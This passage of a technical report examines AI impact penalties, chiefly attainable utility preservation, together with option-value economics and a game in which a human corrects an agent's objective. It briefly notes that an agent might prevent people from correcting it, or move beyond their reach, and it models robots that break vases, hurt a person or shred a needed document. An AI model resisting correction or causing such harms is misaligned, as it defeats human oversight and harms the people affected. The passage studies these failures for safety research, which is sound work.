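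The version that learns without a model of its environment trained for 6,000 episodes, acting at random in the first 4,000. Each trial used a new set of auxiliary goals (30 by default), and the published performance curves average 50 trials. This agent reached the best outcome in every environment except Correction.

Turner and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. All the agents in the table below, except the model-free and standard agents, plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The table leaves out Correction.

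| Agent | Options | Damage | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome |
| AUP without a model | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome | Fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Best outcome | Best outcome | Fails | Best outcome |
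| AUP, penalty for losses only | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome | Best outcome |
| Relative reachability | Best outcome | Best outcome | Fails | Best outcome |
| Standard Q-learning, no penalty | Fails | Fails | Best outcome | Best outcome |

The standard agent goes straight to its goal, so it traps the crate and hits the person. It passes Offset and Interference because these test for bad incentives that only a penalty would introduce. All the penalised agents avoid trapping the crate and hitting the person, whatever their baseline.

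Most of these changes don't alter the random goals, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about whether random goals are a good choice. The exception is relative reachability, which in effect has one auxiliary goal for each state. It does just as well in Options and Damage, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. So quite different sets of goals give the same protection in environments this small.

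Turner and colleagues reason that if attainable values were uncorrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before getting one that resembled "don't have side effects". In Options, about five random goals were enough, which suggests that attainable values there are correlated.

The discount factor $\gamma$ also mattered. When $\gamma$ is low, a random goal's value depends mostly on the rewards in nearby cells, so a single step changes it a lot and the agent incurs a large penalty just for moving. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the value depends on rewards throughout the environment, so ordinary movement changes it less, but the agent needs more experience to learn the values. In Options, the best setting was about 0.996.

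The random goals may not be the only reason the method works. Turner said on AXRP that comparing actions with inaction already gives the agent a little information, namely that doing nothing is a good way to stay able to do the right thing. This is true in Options, where a crate that nobody touches stays where it is. The comparison would help less if the agent had to make irreversible choices quickly, and Turner expects impact measures to have a lot of trouble in such environments.

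### SafeLife, 2020

It was unclear whether these results would hold in larger environments. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, who had built a set of much larger test environments called SafeLife, wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to large environments that change by themselves. Turner and colleagues worked on this problem the following year.

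SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. No cell appears or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so it can wreck a moving pattern by walking up to it. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Many levels also contain green patterns, which don't affect the reward.

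The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. It measures roughly how far cells would have to move to turn one layout into the other. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

These environments have billions of states, so an agent could not learn the value of a goal that gives each state its own random reward. The experimenters instead used a single auxiliary goal, which they produced with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. The autoencoder then learned to reduce each screen to one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of that reward it could attain from different situations. It trained on the task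 for the remaining 3.9 million steps, while the penalty weight $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The table compares AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy version (append-still-easy) | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells (prune-still-easy) | About 75% | About the same |
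| Build grey cells among more green ones (append-still) | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Build grey cells while new yellow cells keep appearing (append-spawn) | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

AUP did worst on reward in append-still, where its episodes lasted about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO. The append-spawn result is the most impressive of the four because the environment keeps changing whether or not the agent acts. Turner and colleagues also tried a crude penalty on every cell that differs from its starting value. The agent with this penalty wandered erratically in append-spawn and usually earned no reward.

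The crude penalty was competitive with AUP in the other three tasks. It caused fewer side effects in prune-still-easy and append-still, although it always earned less task reward. Turner and colleagues explain that these levels are static, so counting changed cells nearly measures the side-effect score.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs on append-still-easy, AUP with the same default settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, versus 28% as many in the main comparison. AUP's results seem to depend on which levels the experimenters happened to generate. They trained each agent on a set of eight levels and, in the main comparison, tested it on the same ones. Side effects tended to rise with more training levels, though even AUP's worst setting caused fewer than PPO.

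In the gridworlds, adding random auxiliary goals had reduced side effects without hurting performance on the task. In SafeLife, one goal worked well but more than two worked poorly, which surprised Turner and colleagues. Compressing the screen to more than one number also usually increased side effects, probably because the resulting goals were harder to learn. At a final $\lambda$ of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

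Turner and colleagues suspect that one goal is enough because destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of most goals, so measuring almost any single goal will detect the damage. But they also note that AUP often learned the task faster than PPO, which suggests that the penalty may have guided the agent's learning in some way unrelated to keeping goals attainable.

The auxiliary goal is also less arbitrary than those in the gridworlds, because the autoencoder learned to summarise pictures that include green cells. A variant that used a random combination of pixels instead reduced side effects only slightly in three tasks. The paper describes this variant's results on append-spawn inconsistently, first as extremely poor and then as matching AUP's reward while removing 48% of PPO's side effects.

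Larger tests with random goals don't seem to have followed. In 2022, Turner and colleagues returned to the Options and Damage environments and left larger ones to future work. AUP outscored an ordinary agent on 78% of 1,000 held-out random objectives in Options and 49% in Damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applied the same form of penalty to language-model agents, but used purpose-built evaluators instead of random goals. Turner had lost some enthusiasm by 2021. He said on the AXRP podcast that even if designers could set an advanced AI's permitted impact with a knob, he would expect competing companies to turn it up too far.

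### How broad does a loss have to be?

In all of these tests, the side effects remove many possibilities at once. Once the crate is in the corner, for example, the agent can't reach any state in which the crate is elsewhere. The following model shows what happens when a loss is narrower. The model and its applications are original to this report.

Suppose the agent can finish in any one of $n$ end states and collects that state's reward once, without discounting. A random goal gives each end state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. The attainable value of the goal is then the largest of $n$ random draws. All $n$ draws are below $x$ with probability $x^n$, so the expected largest draw is

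$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is the average attainable value over random goals. Turner's dissertation has an example with the same kind of rewards, where POWER, the normalised version of this average, is 3/4 in one state and 2/3 in another, which fit $n = 3$ and $n = 2$.

If an action removes some end states and adds none, no goal can become more attainable. The expected AUP penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is therefore the fall in $n/(n+1)$. The last two columns of the table give the chance that the action removes the top-ranked end state for at least one auxiliary goal.

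| End states before and after | Average loss | With 5 random goals | With 30 random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 0.076 | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 to 500 | 0.001 | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 to 999 | 0.000001 | 0.5% | 3% |

The top row may explain why five goals were enough in Options. If an action removes half of the end states, each random goal has an even chance of losing its highest-value end state, so the chance that all five keep theirs is 1 in 32. The goals in this model are unrelated to one another and to "don't have side effects", so their attainable values fall together only because they all depend on the same set of end states. Turner and colleagues were therefore right to infer a correlation from the success of five goals, but it may hold only for actions that remove a large share of what the agent could do.

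The bottom row is the case that should worry a designer. Suppose a robot can bring its owner any one of 1,000 documents, and it shreds one of them to save time. The owner wanted that document and has no use for the others. If the true objective pays 1 for delivering it and 0 otherwise, its attainable value falls from 1 to 0. The average random goal loses

$$\frac{1000}{1001} - \frac{999}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}001{,}000},$$

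or about 0.000001.

Part of the reason is that the shredded document is rarely the most valuable one under a random goal. The chance is 1 in 1,000 for each goal, and the chance that it happens for at least one of thirty goals is $1 - 0.999^{30}$, or about 3%. Even then, the penalty is small because the second-best document is still available. With 1,000 uniform draws, the best and second best differ by about 0.001 on average, and dividing by thirty goals reduces this to about 0.00003. The owner has no second document that is nearly as good, so premise 3 fails.

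Random goals are good for detecting broad losses but almost useless for detecting narrow ones, and raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve this. If shredding the document increases the proxy reward by 0.2, an average penalty of 0.000001 outweighs the gain only when $\lambda$ is above about 200,000. At that weight, an action that removed half of the documents would be penalized by about 200, and the robot would probably avoid any action that even slightly affected what it could do later.

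Even broad losses become hard to measure in a large enough world. Halving 1,000 end states produces a measured loss of 0.001, and halving a billion produces a loss of about a billionth, because a nearly perfect state almost always remains for every random goal. Discounting helps by making distant states count for less, which limits how many alternatives are worth having. Coarser goals also help, because they give the same reward to large groups of states. The single number in SafeLife is probably an example.

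Random goals weaken the penalty in the room example as well. Suppose the only end states are combinations of the vase's condition (whole, broken or made into a mosaic) and whether the robot has entered the locked room. After the careful route, or after doing nothing, three end states are available and the average attainable value is 0.75. Breaking the vase leaves two, for an average of 0.67. Taking the key raises the number to six, for an average of 0.86. The penalty for the vase route is about 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the hand-picked goals. At $\lambda = 1$ the vase route scores 0.92 and the careful route scores 0.8. The careful route wins only if $\lambda$ exceeds 2.4. The penalty for the hurtful route is still zero.

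For practical use, Turner and colleagues suggested auxiliary goals they considered better than random ones. An agent would first learn to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and those tasks would then become the auxiliary goals, so that the penalty would respond to anything that affected them. In the documents example, a single goal of delivering the right document would be enough. If it were one of thirty auxiliary goals, completely losing the ability to achieve it would add 1/30 to the penalty, more than 30,000 times the average for random goals. But somebody would have to know beforehand that this document might matter.

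## Is preserving options the right response to not knowing the objective?

An agent with randomly drawn auxiliary goals stays able to do many things nobody wants done, and its designers hope this also protects what people do want. One could make a firmer argument by starting from uncertainty about the objective and working out how much each option is worth. Economists had such an argument for human planners by the 1970s, and in 2022 Turner and colleagues derived one for AI agents.

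### Irreversible choices made before learning

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who must decide whether to develop wild land. The development is irreversible, and the planner learns only later whether it was a good idea. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set out the argument with two periods. Developing now brings a known benefit $b$ in the first period. In the second period, developed land brings a gain $g$ with probability $q$ and a loss $l$ with probability $1-q$. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice in each period is to develop everything or nothing.

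The planner can expect the following totals:

- Developing now gives $b + qg - (1-q)l$.
- Waiting without learning anything gives $qg - (1-q)l$, or 0 if that is negative, since the planner can leave the land alone for good.
- Waiting and learning the truth before the second period gives $qg$, because the planner then develops only in the good case.

Suppose $q = 0.6$, $g = 10$, $l = 8$ and $b = 2$ (the numbers are invented). Developing now is worth 4.8. Waiting is worth 2.8 to a planner who will learn nothing and 6 to one who will learn. So the first planner should develop now and the second should wait, even though they face the same land and the same odds.

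Arrow and Fisher called the extra 3.2 the *quasi-option value* of preservation. A planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average leaves it out and develops too readily. In this model it equals the smaller of $qg$ and $(1-q)l$, so it is always positive. The economist A. M. Freeman disputed this, but Fisher and Hanemann reply that he confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Irreversibility is a reason to wait, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. If $b$ were 4 instead of 2, developing now would be worth 6.8 and would beat waiting, even for a planner who expected to learn.

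According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. How the planner learns also matters. In the case discussed so far, the information arrives whatever the planner does, which Fisher and Hanemann call *independent learning*. Under *dependent learning*, the planner has to develop some of the land to get the information. Their example is an oil company that can drill exploratory wells to learn whether a structure off the California coast holds commercial quantities of oil.

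Dependent learning can reverse the advice. Suppose the numbers are the same, but the planner learns the truth only by developing at least 1% of the land in the first period. Leaving all of it alone is now worth only 2.8, because the planner learns nothing. Developing 1% is worth about 5.99, and developing everything is still worth 4.8, so the best choice is a small, irreversible experiment. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common in environmental decisions, though they regard this as an empirical question. For example, biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some of the conclusions need to change when the planner can choose any level of development between none and all.

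### Reading a taste for options as uncertainty

Arrow and Fisher start from uncertainty and derive a reason to keep options open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, reasons in the opposite direction. He starts with a person's ranking of *menus*, or sets of items from which the person will later choose one, and asks when the ranking looks like that of someone unsure of their future tastes.

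People who are sure of their tastes value a menu by its best item. For them, a restaurant that serves both fish and steak is exactly as good as the better of two restaurants that each serve one. Kreps allows the combined menu to be strictly better than either. He assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, and adds two axioms:

1. A menu is at least as good as any menu it contains.
2. If adding some items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding the same items to a larger menu doesn't improve that one either.

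The second, less obvious axiom implies that if adding chicken to a menu of steak makes it no better, then adding chicken to a menu of steak and fish makes that no better either. If uncertainty about tastes is the only reason to want more choice, chicken fails to improve the first menu only because the diner will never be in a mood to prefer it to steak, and steak is also on the second menu.

For a finite set of items, Kreps's theorem states that a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when there are a finite set $S$ of possible future tastes and a function $U(z,s)$, the utility of item $z$ under taste $s$, such that the ranking orders menus by

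$$v(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{z \in x} U(z,s).$$

For each possible taste, the formula takes the value of the best item on the menu, and it adds up these values. Apart from the missing probabilities, this is average attainable value, with menus in place of situations and tastes in place of auxiliary goals.

So somebody who values options in a way that fits the axioms behaves as if they had a weighted list of possible objectives, even if they have never written one down. The simplest rule is to count the options. This rule fits the formula if each item has one taste that gives it a utility of 1 and gives every other item 0. Counting options is therefore equivalent to believing that people want exactly one of the available things, that each is equally likely to be the one they want, and that each would matter equally. These are strong assumptions, even though a designer might use a count to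 avoid making assumptions about what people want.

The theorem doesn't determine the probabilities. If the diner is half as likely to be in the mood for fish but would enjoy it twice as much, $v$ doesn't change. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard representations of this kind can't distinguish tastes from beliefs about them. He addresses this by letting the choice between menus depend on observable circumstances. For an AI agent, an outcome that is probably harmless but might be terrible can have the same weight as one that is likely to be mildly bad, so an observer couldn't tell which belief the designer had in mind from the options the agent protects.

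Nehring (1999) interprets a preference for flexibility as a response to contingencies that people expect to arise but can't foresee. A designer who is sure they have forgotten something is in a similar position. They don't need to describe the tastes in $S$, but they still need the weights, because any rule for valuing options that fits Kreps's axioms already contains them.

### The delayed-specification game

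In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues apply Arrow and Fisher's question to an agent that acts over many steps. They use an *assistance game*, in which a human and an AI agent share a reward function that only the human initially knows. The agent begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible objectives. At a random time $t$, the human tells it the true objective. Until then, the agent sees the full state of the world but learns nothing more about the objective.

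The paper gives the example of an empty restaurant, where the staff don't know what they will have to cook, so they should prepare for a range of likely orders. Likewise, an Uber driver without a passenger may wait where several likely customers would be easy to reach.

The proof starts with a single objective $R$ and a single correction time. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy before correction. Once the agent knows $R$, it can't do better than to act optimally for it, so from step $t$ onwards it collects the attainable value of $R$, written $V_R(s_t)$. Its total reward is

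$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^t V_R(s_t).$$

Now average over the prior. Before correction, the agent has no information about which objective is true, so its path through the states can't depend on $R$. The average of $R(s_i)$ over objectives is therefore just $\bar R(s_i)$, the average reward of that state. In the same way, the average of $V_R(s_t)$ is the average attainable value $\bar V(s_t)$. The timing of the correction doesn't depend on the path either, so the expected total is

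$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \bar V(s_t)\right],$$

where the expectation covers the correction time and any randomness in the path. The best policy before correction maximises average reward up to the correction plus average attainable value at that moment.

Turner and colleagues write the second term with POWER, which leaves out the reward of the current state and rescales the rest. The two are related by

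$$\bar V(s) = \bar R(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}(s).$$

The derivation doesn't assume that options are valuable. Their value follows from the definition of $\bar V$, which averages the best the agent could do for each objective. This average is at least as high as the best the agent could do for the average objective. Suppose the restaurant will get an order for either pasta or curry, with equal probability, and earns 1 for serving what the customer ordered. Stocking only one dish is worth 0.5, while stocking both is worth 1, because the kitchen will know the order before it cooks. Averaging the two orders first would hide this difference, since each dish would then earn 0.5 and stocking both would be worth no more than stocking one. The planner who ignored future learning made the same mistake with the land.

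In this game, the agent preserves options because it is uncertain about the objective, and the prior determines how much each option is worth. The prior also affects the first term. If the prior assigns some probability to a state being very bad, $\bar R$ is lower there, and the agent has a reason to avoid that state even if visiting it would eliminate no options. Impact penalties usually approximate only the second term and use the proxy reward for the first.

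### A fixed chance of correction at each step

In general, an agent that doesn't know its objective has to plan over everything it might later learn. Problems of this type are PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects to find a fast method that solves all of them. The calculation is much simpler if the human corrects the agent with the same probability $p$ at every step.

A reward at step $i$ counts in the first term only if the correction hasn't arrived by then, which has probability $(1-p)^i$. The correction arrives at exactly step $t$ with probability $(1-p)^{t-1}p$. Substituting these gives

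$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1-p)^i \gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{t-1} p\, \gamma^t\, \bar V(s_t)\right].$$

The agent can't change the state it starts in, so the terms for step 0 don't affect the choice of policy. Collecting the others step by step, and ignoring a constant factor, leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward and discount factor

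$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V(s), \qquad \gamma' = (1-p)\gamma.$$

If a correction has the same probability $p$ of arriving at each step, the distribution of the remaining wait doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited. The best action therefore depends only on the current state, and standard methods can solve the problem. The total wait follows a geometric distribution, which assumes the least of any distribution over whole numbers of steps with a given average, because it has the maximum entropy. A designer who knows only that a correction will come after 50 steps on average should therefore set $p$ to 0.02.

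Attainable value can matter in $R'$ even though its weight is small at $p = 0.02$, because it adds up rewards over the whole future and, at $\gamma = 0.996$, can be 250 times the reward of a single step. If an action lowers $\bar V$ by $L$ from the next step onwards, the agent loses $L$ times the expected value of $\gamma^t$. The loss is about $0.83L$ if the average wait is 50 steps, $0.20L$ if it is 1,000 and $0.02L$ if it is 10,000.

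In the limit where the correction never comes, the second term disappears and the agent can't do better than maximise average reward. It should then use up any option that gets in the way, because nobody will ever tell it what the option was for. If the correction instead arrives before the agent has acted, its policy before correction makes no difference.

In another special case, the prior has the same $\bar R$ in every state, so the first term is the same for every policy and only average attainable value matters. This happens when each state's reward is drawn independently from one distribution, as with the random goals in the 2019 gridworlds. Taken literally as a prior, those goals would give the agent no reason to carry out its task before correction. AUP supplies that reason by adding the proxy reward separately. A consistent prior would have to be centred on the proxy, for example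 by treating the true objective as the proxy reward plus random noise. But then the auxiliary goals should also be the proxy plus noise, which would give the agent a reason to stay able to finish its original task.

If average attainable value is the same in every state, only average reward matters, because the agent can't lose anything it would need later. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, rewards before the correction become negligible compared with those in the endless future after it. Even an agent whose prior distinguishes between states should then care only about attainable value and give no weight to harms that end before the correction.

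### What has to be true for the result to hold

The most important assumption, which corresponds to independent learning in the land example, is that correction arrives whatever the agent does. But the designers in *Conservative Agency* correct the agent after watching it, so how soon they correct it depends partly on how visible its mistakes are. An agent that changes nothing may never give them a reason to correct it.

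If correction depends on the agent's behaviour, maximising $J$ as derived above may no longer be right. Suppose the owner of a house won't mention that she cares about the crockery until something breaks. An agent that wants to learn the true objective might then do well to break a cheap cup early, for the same reason that the planner should develop 1% of the land. Asking her would be better, but the game has no action for asking. Turner and colleagues point out other ways that correction can depend on behaviour. The agent may prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its present objective, or it may travel so far that they can't easily reach it.

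The theorem also assumes that the human communicates the whole reward function at once and without error, and that the agent can immediately act optimally for it. Real corrections are usually partial. Someone who sees a broken vase might say "don't break the vases" without mentioning the electrical sockets. The agent then has a narrower prior rather than the true objective, so the attainable value in the theorem overstates what the agent will achieve. The same is true if the agent is a poor optimiser, since an option is worth less to an agent that can't use it.

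Human actions don't change the environment in this game. People can only reveal the objective, so the formula includes only the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues accept that their model of the human is simplistic, though they think it captures many realistic cases.

Finally, the prior has to be reasonable, and the paper acknowledges that it's hard to specify. Turner and colleagues think that behaviour under existing impact penalties doesn't depend much on the prior, but they say this view needs further theory. The example of the robot that shreds one of 1,000 documents suggests that the prior can matter a lot. If the owner wants exactly one document and each is equally likely to be the one, shredding one lowers average attainable value by 1/1,000. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1, the loss was about a thousand times smaller.

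Under either prior, an agent that gains 0.2 by shredding the document should shred it, even if the correction is certain to come and the agent doesn't discount the future. It should keep the document only if its prior gives this particular document at least a 20% chance of being the one the owner wants, or if it assumes that losing the document would be much worse than failing to deliver it. As in Kreps's formula, only the product of probability and stakes matters. So an agent can follow the theorem exactly and still destroy the document its owner needed if its prior is wrong.

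### How close do existing penalties come?

Turner and colleagues describe the future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues as approximately a special case of their own result. In that reward, $1-\gamma$ takes the place of $p$, and a uniform distribution over goal states serves as the prior. The same prior makes Kreps's formula count options. Krakovna and colleagues expect such simple goals to cover a wide range of real ones, because complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can still carry out a task that needs both.

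The match is only approximate. Krakovna and colleagues add the known reward for the current task, whereas the average reward under their uniform prior is the same in every state. They also have to tune $\beta$, the weight on future tasks, while in the theorem the prior and $p$ fix the balance.

Older penalties for irreversibility correspond to a much narrower prior over future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues show that rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is equivalent to assuming that its only future task will be to restore that state. Once the agent can't do this, the reward no longer discourages further damage.

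AUP looks similar to the theorem's solution, and one of the results in the paper makes the similarity explicit. With a fixed chance of correction, a policy is optimal before correction if it maximises

$$\bar R(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\bar V(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - \bar V(s_i)\Big)$$

at the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state that the agent would have reached at step $i$ by following some baseline policy from the beginning, such as doing nothing. The expression has the form of a reward minus a weight times a loss of attainable value, and the weight $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that correction arrives at a given step.

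Turner's dissertation therefore interprets AUP's $\lambda$ as these odds. It adds that $\lambda$ goes to infinity as $p$ goes to 0, and concludes that the agent should be more conservative when it expects correction to come later. This is a slip, and it doesn't appear in the paper. The odds shrink as $p$ does, from 1 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.02 at $p = 0.02$. An agent that expects later correction therefore has less reason to preserve options, as the drop in losses from $0.83L$ to $0.02L$ also shows.

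The baseline in this formula doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, whichever policy is used as the baseline. The baseline policy runs from the beginning whatever the agent does, so subtracting its attainable value changes every policy's score by the same amount. The proof works by inserting such a constant. In AUP, by contrast, the choice of baseline determines whether the agent puts the vase back on the conveyor belt.

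The formula also has no absolute value, so a gain in attainable value raises the agent's score, whereas AUP would penalise it. AUP therefore violates Kreps's first axiom, since adding an option can make a situation worse. If the proxy reward stands in for average reward, no prior over objectives can reproduce AUP's ranking in such a case. Any reason to penalise gains has to come from outside this calculation, for instance from how the agent's abilities might affect other people.

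A penalty on losses alone is easier to justify in these terms. For a fixed baseline, it is equivalent to rewarding, for each auxiliary goal, the smaller of the value attainable now and the value attainable at the baseline. Capping the value of the best item on a menu gives the same number as capping the value of every item and then taking the best. So this penalty fits Kreps's formula, with each utility capped at what was attainable at the baseline. A designer who uses it in effect assumes that people never benefit from anything the baseline couldn't already provide.

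Turner and colleagues say they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to their game. They call choosing a baseline, and choosing whether to penalise all changes or only losses, "more of an art than a science". They leave it to future work to find conditions under which AUP solves the game, or to change AUP so that it does.

### The test on 1,000 objectives

Turner and colleagues had no proof that AUP solves the game, so they measured how well it plays. They used two of the gridworlds from 2019, Options (with the crate) and Damage (with the pacing person). They compared a plain agent, which followed the optimal policy for the task reward, with an AUP agent, which had the same task reward and a penalty based on 20 random auxiliary goals, with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.996$. The episode didn't end at the goal, so an agent could keep collecting reward there while incurring the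 penalty only once. To compensate, they multiplied the task reward by $1-\gamma$.

Each agent was corrected at step 10. Its score on a given true objective was the reward it had collected by then plus the discounted value it could still attain on that objective from the state it had reached. Neither agent saw the objectives used for scoring. The first test used 1,000 random objectives.

| AUP's score minus the plain agent's | Options | Damage |
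|---|---|---|
| Random objectives on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Mean difference, random objectives | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference, random objectives | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended objective | 472 | 495 |
| Inverse of the intended objective | −2 | −20 |

In Options, AUP's average advantage is about 6% of 250, the maximum an agent could attain for a random objective. In Damage, it is about half a percent, and AUP did slightly worse than the plain agent on most objectives. The averages are higher than the medians because AUP gained a lot on a minority of objectives.

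Turner and colleagues are unsure why the two environments differ. One possible explanation is that an agent can leave a crate wherever a random objective rewards it most, so keeping the crate movable gives the agent many states it can reach and stay in. The agent can't make the pacing person stand still, so the reward in most places keeps changing while the person is there. For many random objectives, the best plan after correction may therefore be to knock the person out of the way and settle in one good cell. An AUP agent can still do that after the correction, a few steps later than the plain agent, which would explain why the median is so close to zero. If this explanation is right, keeping the person unharmed adds almost no value under a typical random objective.

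The intended objective gives a reward of 1 for being at the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect. AUP's advantages of 472 and 495 are close to 500, the discounted total of a penalty of 2 at every step. So nearly all of the difference comes from the plain agent causing a side effect that it can't undo. Turner and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since they designed AUP to pass these tests.

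The inverse objective rewards the agent for trapping the crate or hitting the person. AUP can still cause the side effect after the correction, so it loses only the 2 and 20 points it would have earned in the first ten steps. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that AUP keeps options open instead of guessing what people want. The plain agent does well on one of the two objectives and very badly on its opposite, whereas the AUP agent does well or nearly as well on both.

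Another experiment in the paper's appendix is harder to interpret. Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the AUP penalty and found that the agent behaved exactly as before in both environments. As written, the new formula subtracts the average change in attainable value, so it rewards the agent for losing options, which should have encouraged it to trap the crate. Either the formula contains a sign error or these two environments can't distinguish penalties that should have opposite effects.

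The random scoring objectives also come from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary goals, so the test measures whether protecting 20 random goals protects other goals of the same kind. Of the objectives used for scoring, only the intended one and its inverse represent anything a person might care about. The experimenters chose gridworlds this small so they could calculate attainable values exactly, which wouldn't have been feasible in SafeLife.

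### Option-value scores for the four routes

The room example can be scored the same way. Suppose the robot crosses the room and then learns which of three end states people want: the intact vase, the mosaic or entry to the locked room. The three are equally likely, there is no discounting, and the proxy reward stands in for average reward before correction. A route's score is then its proxy reward plus its average attainable value.

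| Option | Proxy reward | Average attainable value | Option-value score | AUP score ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Careful route | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.8 |
| Vase route | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Hurtful route | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| Key route | 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

Both methods rank the careful route above the vase route. Option value would do so with any weight on attainable value above 0.6, the same threshold as for $\lambda$ under AUP. The rankings differ most on the key route. Option value ranks it first, because a robot with the key can satisfy whichever of the three wishes people turn out to have. AUP ranks it below even the hurtful route, which earns the same proxy reward but leaves fewer options.

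As under AUP, the hurtful route scores higher than the careful one at every weight, because both routes leave the same end states available. A robot that followed the theorem in full would also use $\bar R$ to score the crossing itself, and the hurtful route would score lower if the robot's prior gave any probability to people objecting to injuries. The proxy reward has no term for injuries, so using it instead of $\bar R$ leaves that route's score at 1.67.

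## How does an agent plan when it thinks an outcome may be forbidden?

The hurtful route scored higher than the careful one on option value because the score gave no weight to the possibility that people object to injuries. An agent that is unsure which outcomes are prohibited considers such possibilities, and it must choose a plan before anyone tells it which are true.

### Three decision rules

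Let $H$ be the set of hypotheses about what people forbid, and $P(h)$ the probability of hypothesis $h$. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward of policy $\pi$, and $q_h(\pi)$ the chance that $\pi$ does something forbidden under $h$. A violation carries a penalty $c$, in the same units as the proxy reward.

The agent can subtract the expected cost:

$$\max_\pi \; V(\pi) - c\sum_{h \in H} P(h)\, q_h(\pi).$$

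An agent that plans by expected value treats a 10% chance of losing 10 the same as a certain loss of 1. This matches the average-reward term in the delayed-specification game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such an agent behaves as if it were sure of the average reward function, so its uncertainty doesn't make it any more cautious.

A designer who can't put a price on a violation can cap its probability instead:

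$$\max_\pi \; V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h \in H} P(h)\, q_h(\pi) \le \varepsilon.$$

Here the cost drops out, so a disaster and a nuisance get the same cap unless the designer sets separate ones.

The agent can also guard against the worst hypothesis. If $V_h(\pi) = V(\pi) - c\,q_h(\pi)$ is what the policy is worth when $h$ is true, it chooses

$$\max_\pi \min_{h \in H} V_h(\pi).$$

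Probabilities now matter only for deciding which hypotheses belong in $H$. A hypothesis in $H$ counts the same whether its probability is 1% or 60%.

A variant of this rule looks at *regret*, which is how much more the agent could have earned if it had known $h$:

$$\min_\pi \max_{h \in H} \Big[\max_{\pi'} V_h(\pi') - V_h(\pi)\Big].$$

The worst-case rule and the regret rule can lead to different choices. Suppose the robot can take only the careful route, worth 0.8, or the key route, worth 1 if taking the key is allowed. If taking the key is forbidden, a penalty of 0.3 reduces the key route's value to 0.7, so the robot chooses the careful route under the worst-case rule. Under the regret rule it chooses the key route, because its regret would be at most 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the careful route if the key is allowed. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012)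 uses regret both to choose policies and to find the most useful questions to ask about the reward.

For the full room example, suppose the penalty for a violation is 10 and people forbid at most one of three things: breaking the vase (probability 0.1), hurting the person (0.1) or taking the key (0.05). As before, the numbers are invented.

| Option | Proxy reward | Chance it is forbidden | Reward minus expected cost | Worst case | Largest regret |
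|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful route | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Vase route | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −9 | 10 |
| Hurtful route | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | −9 | 10 |
| Key route | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −9 | 10 |

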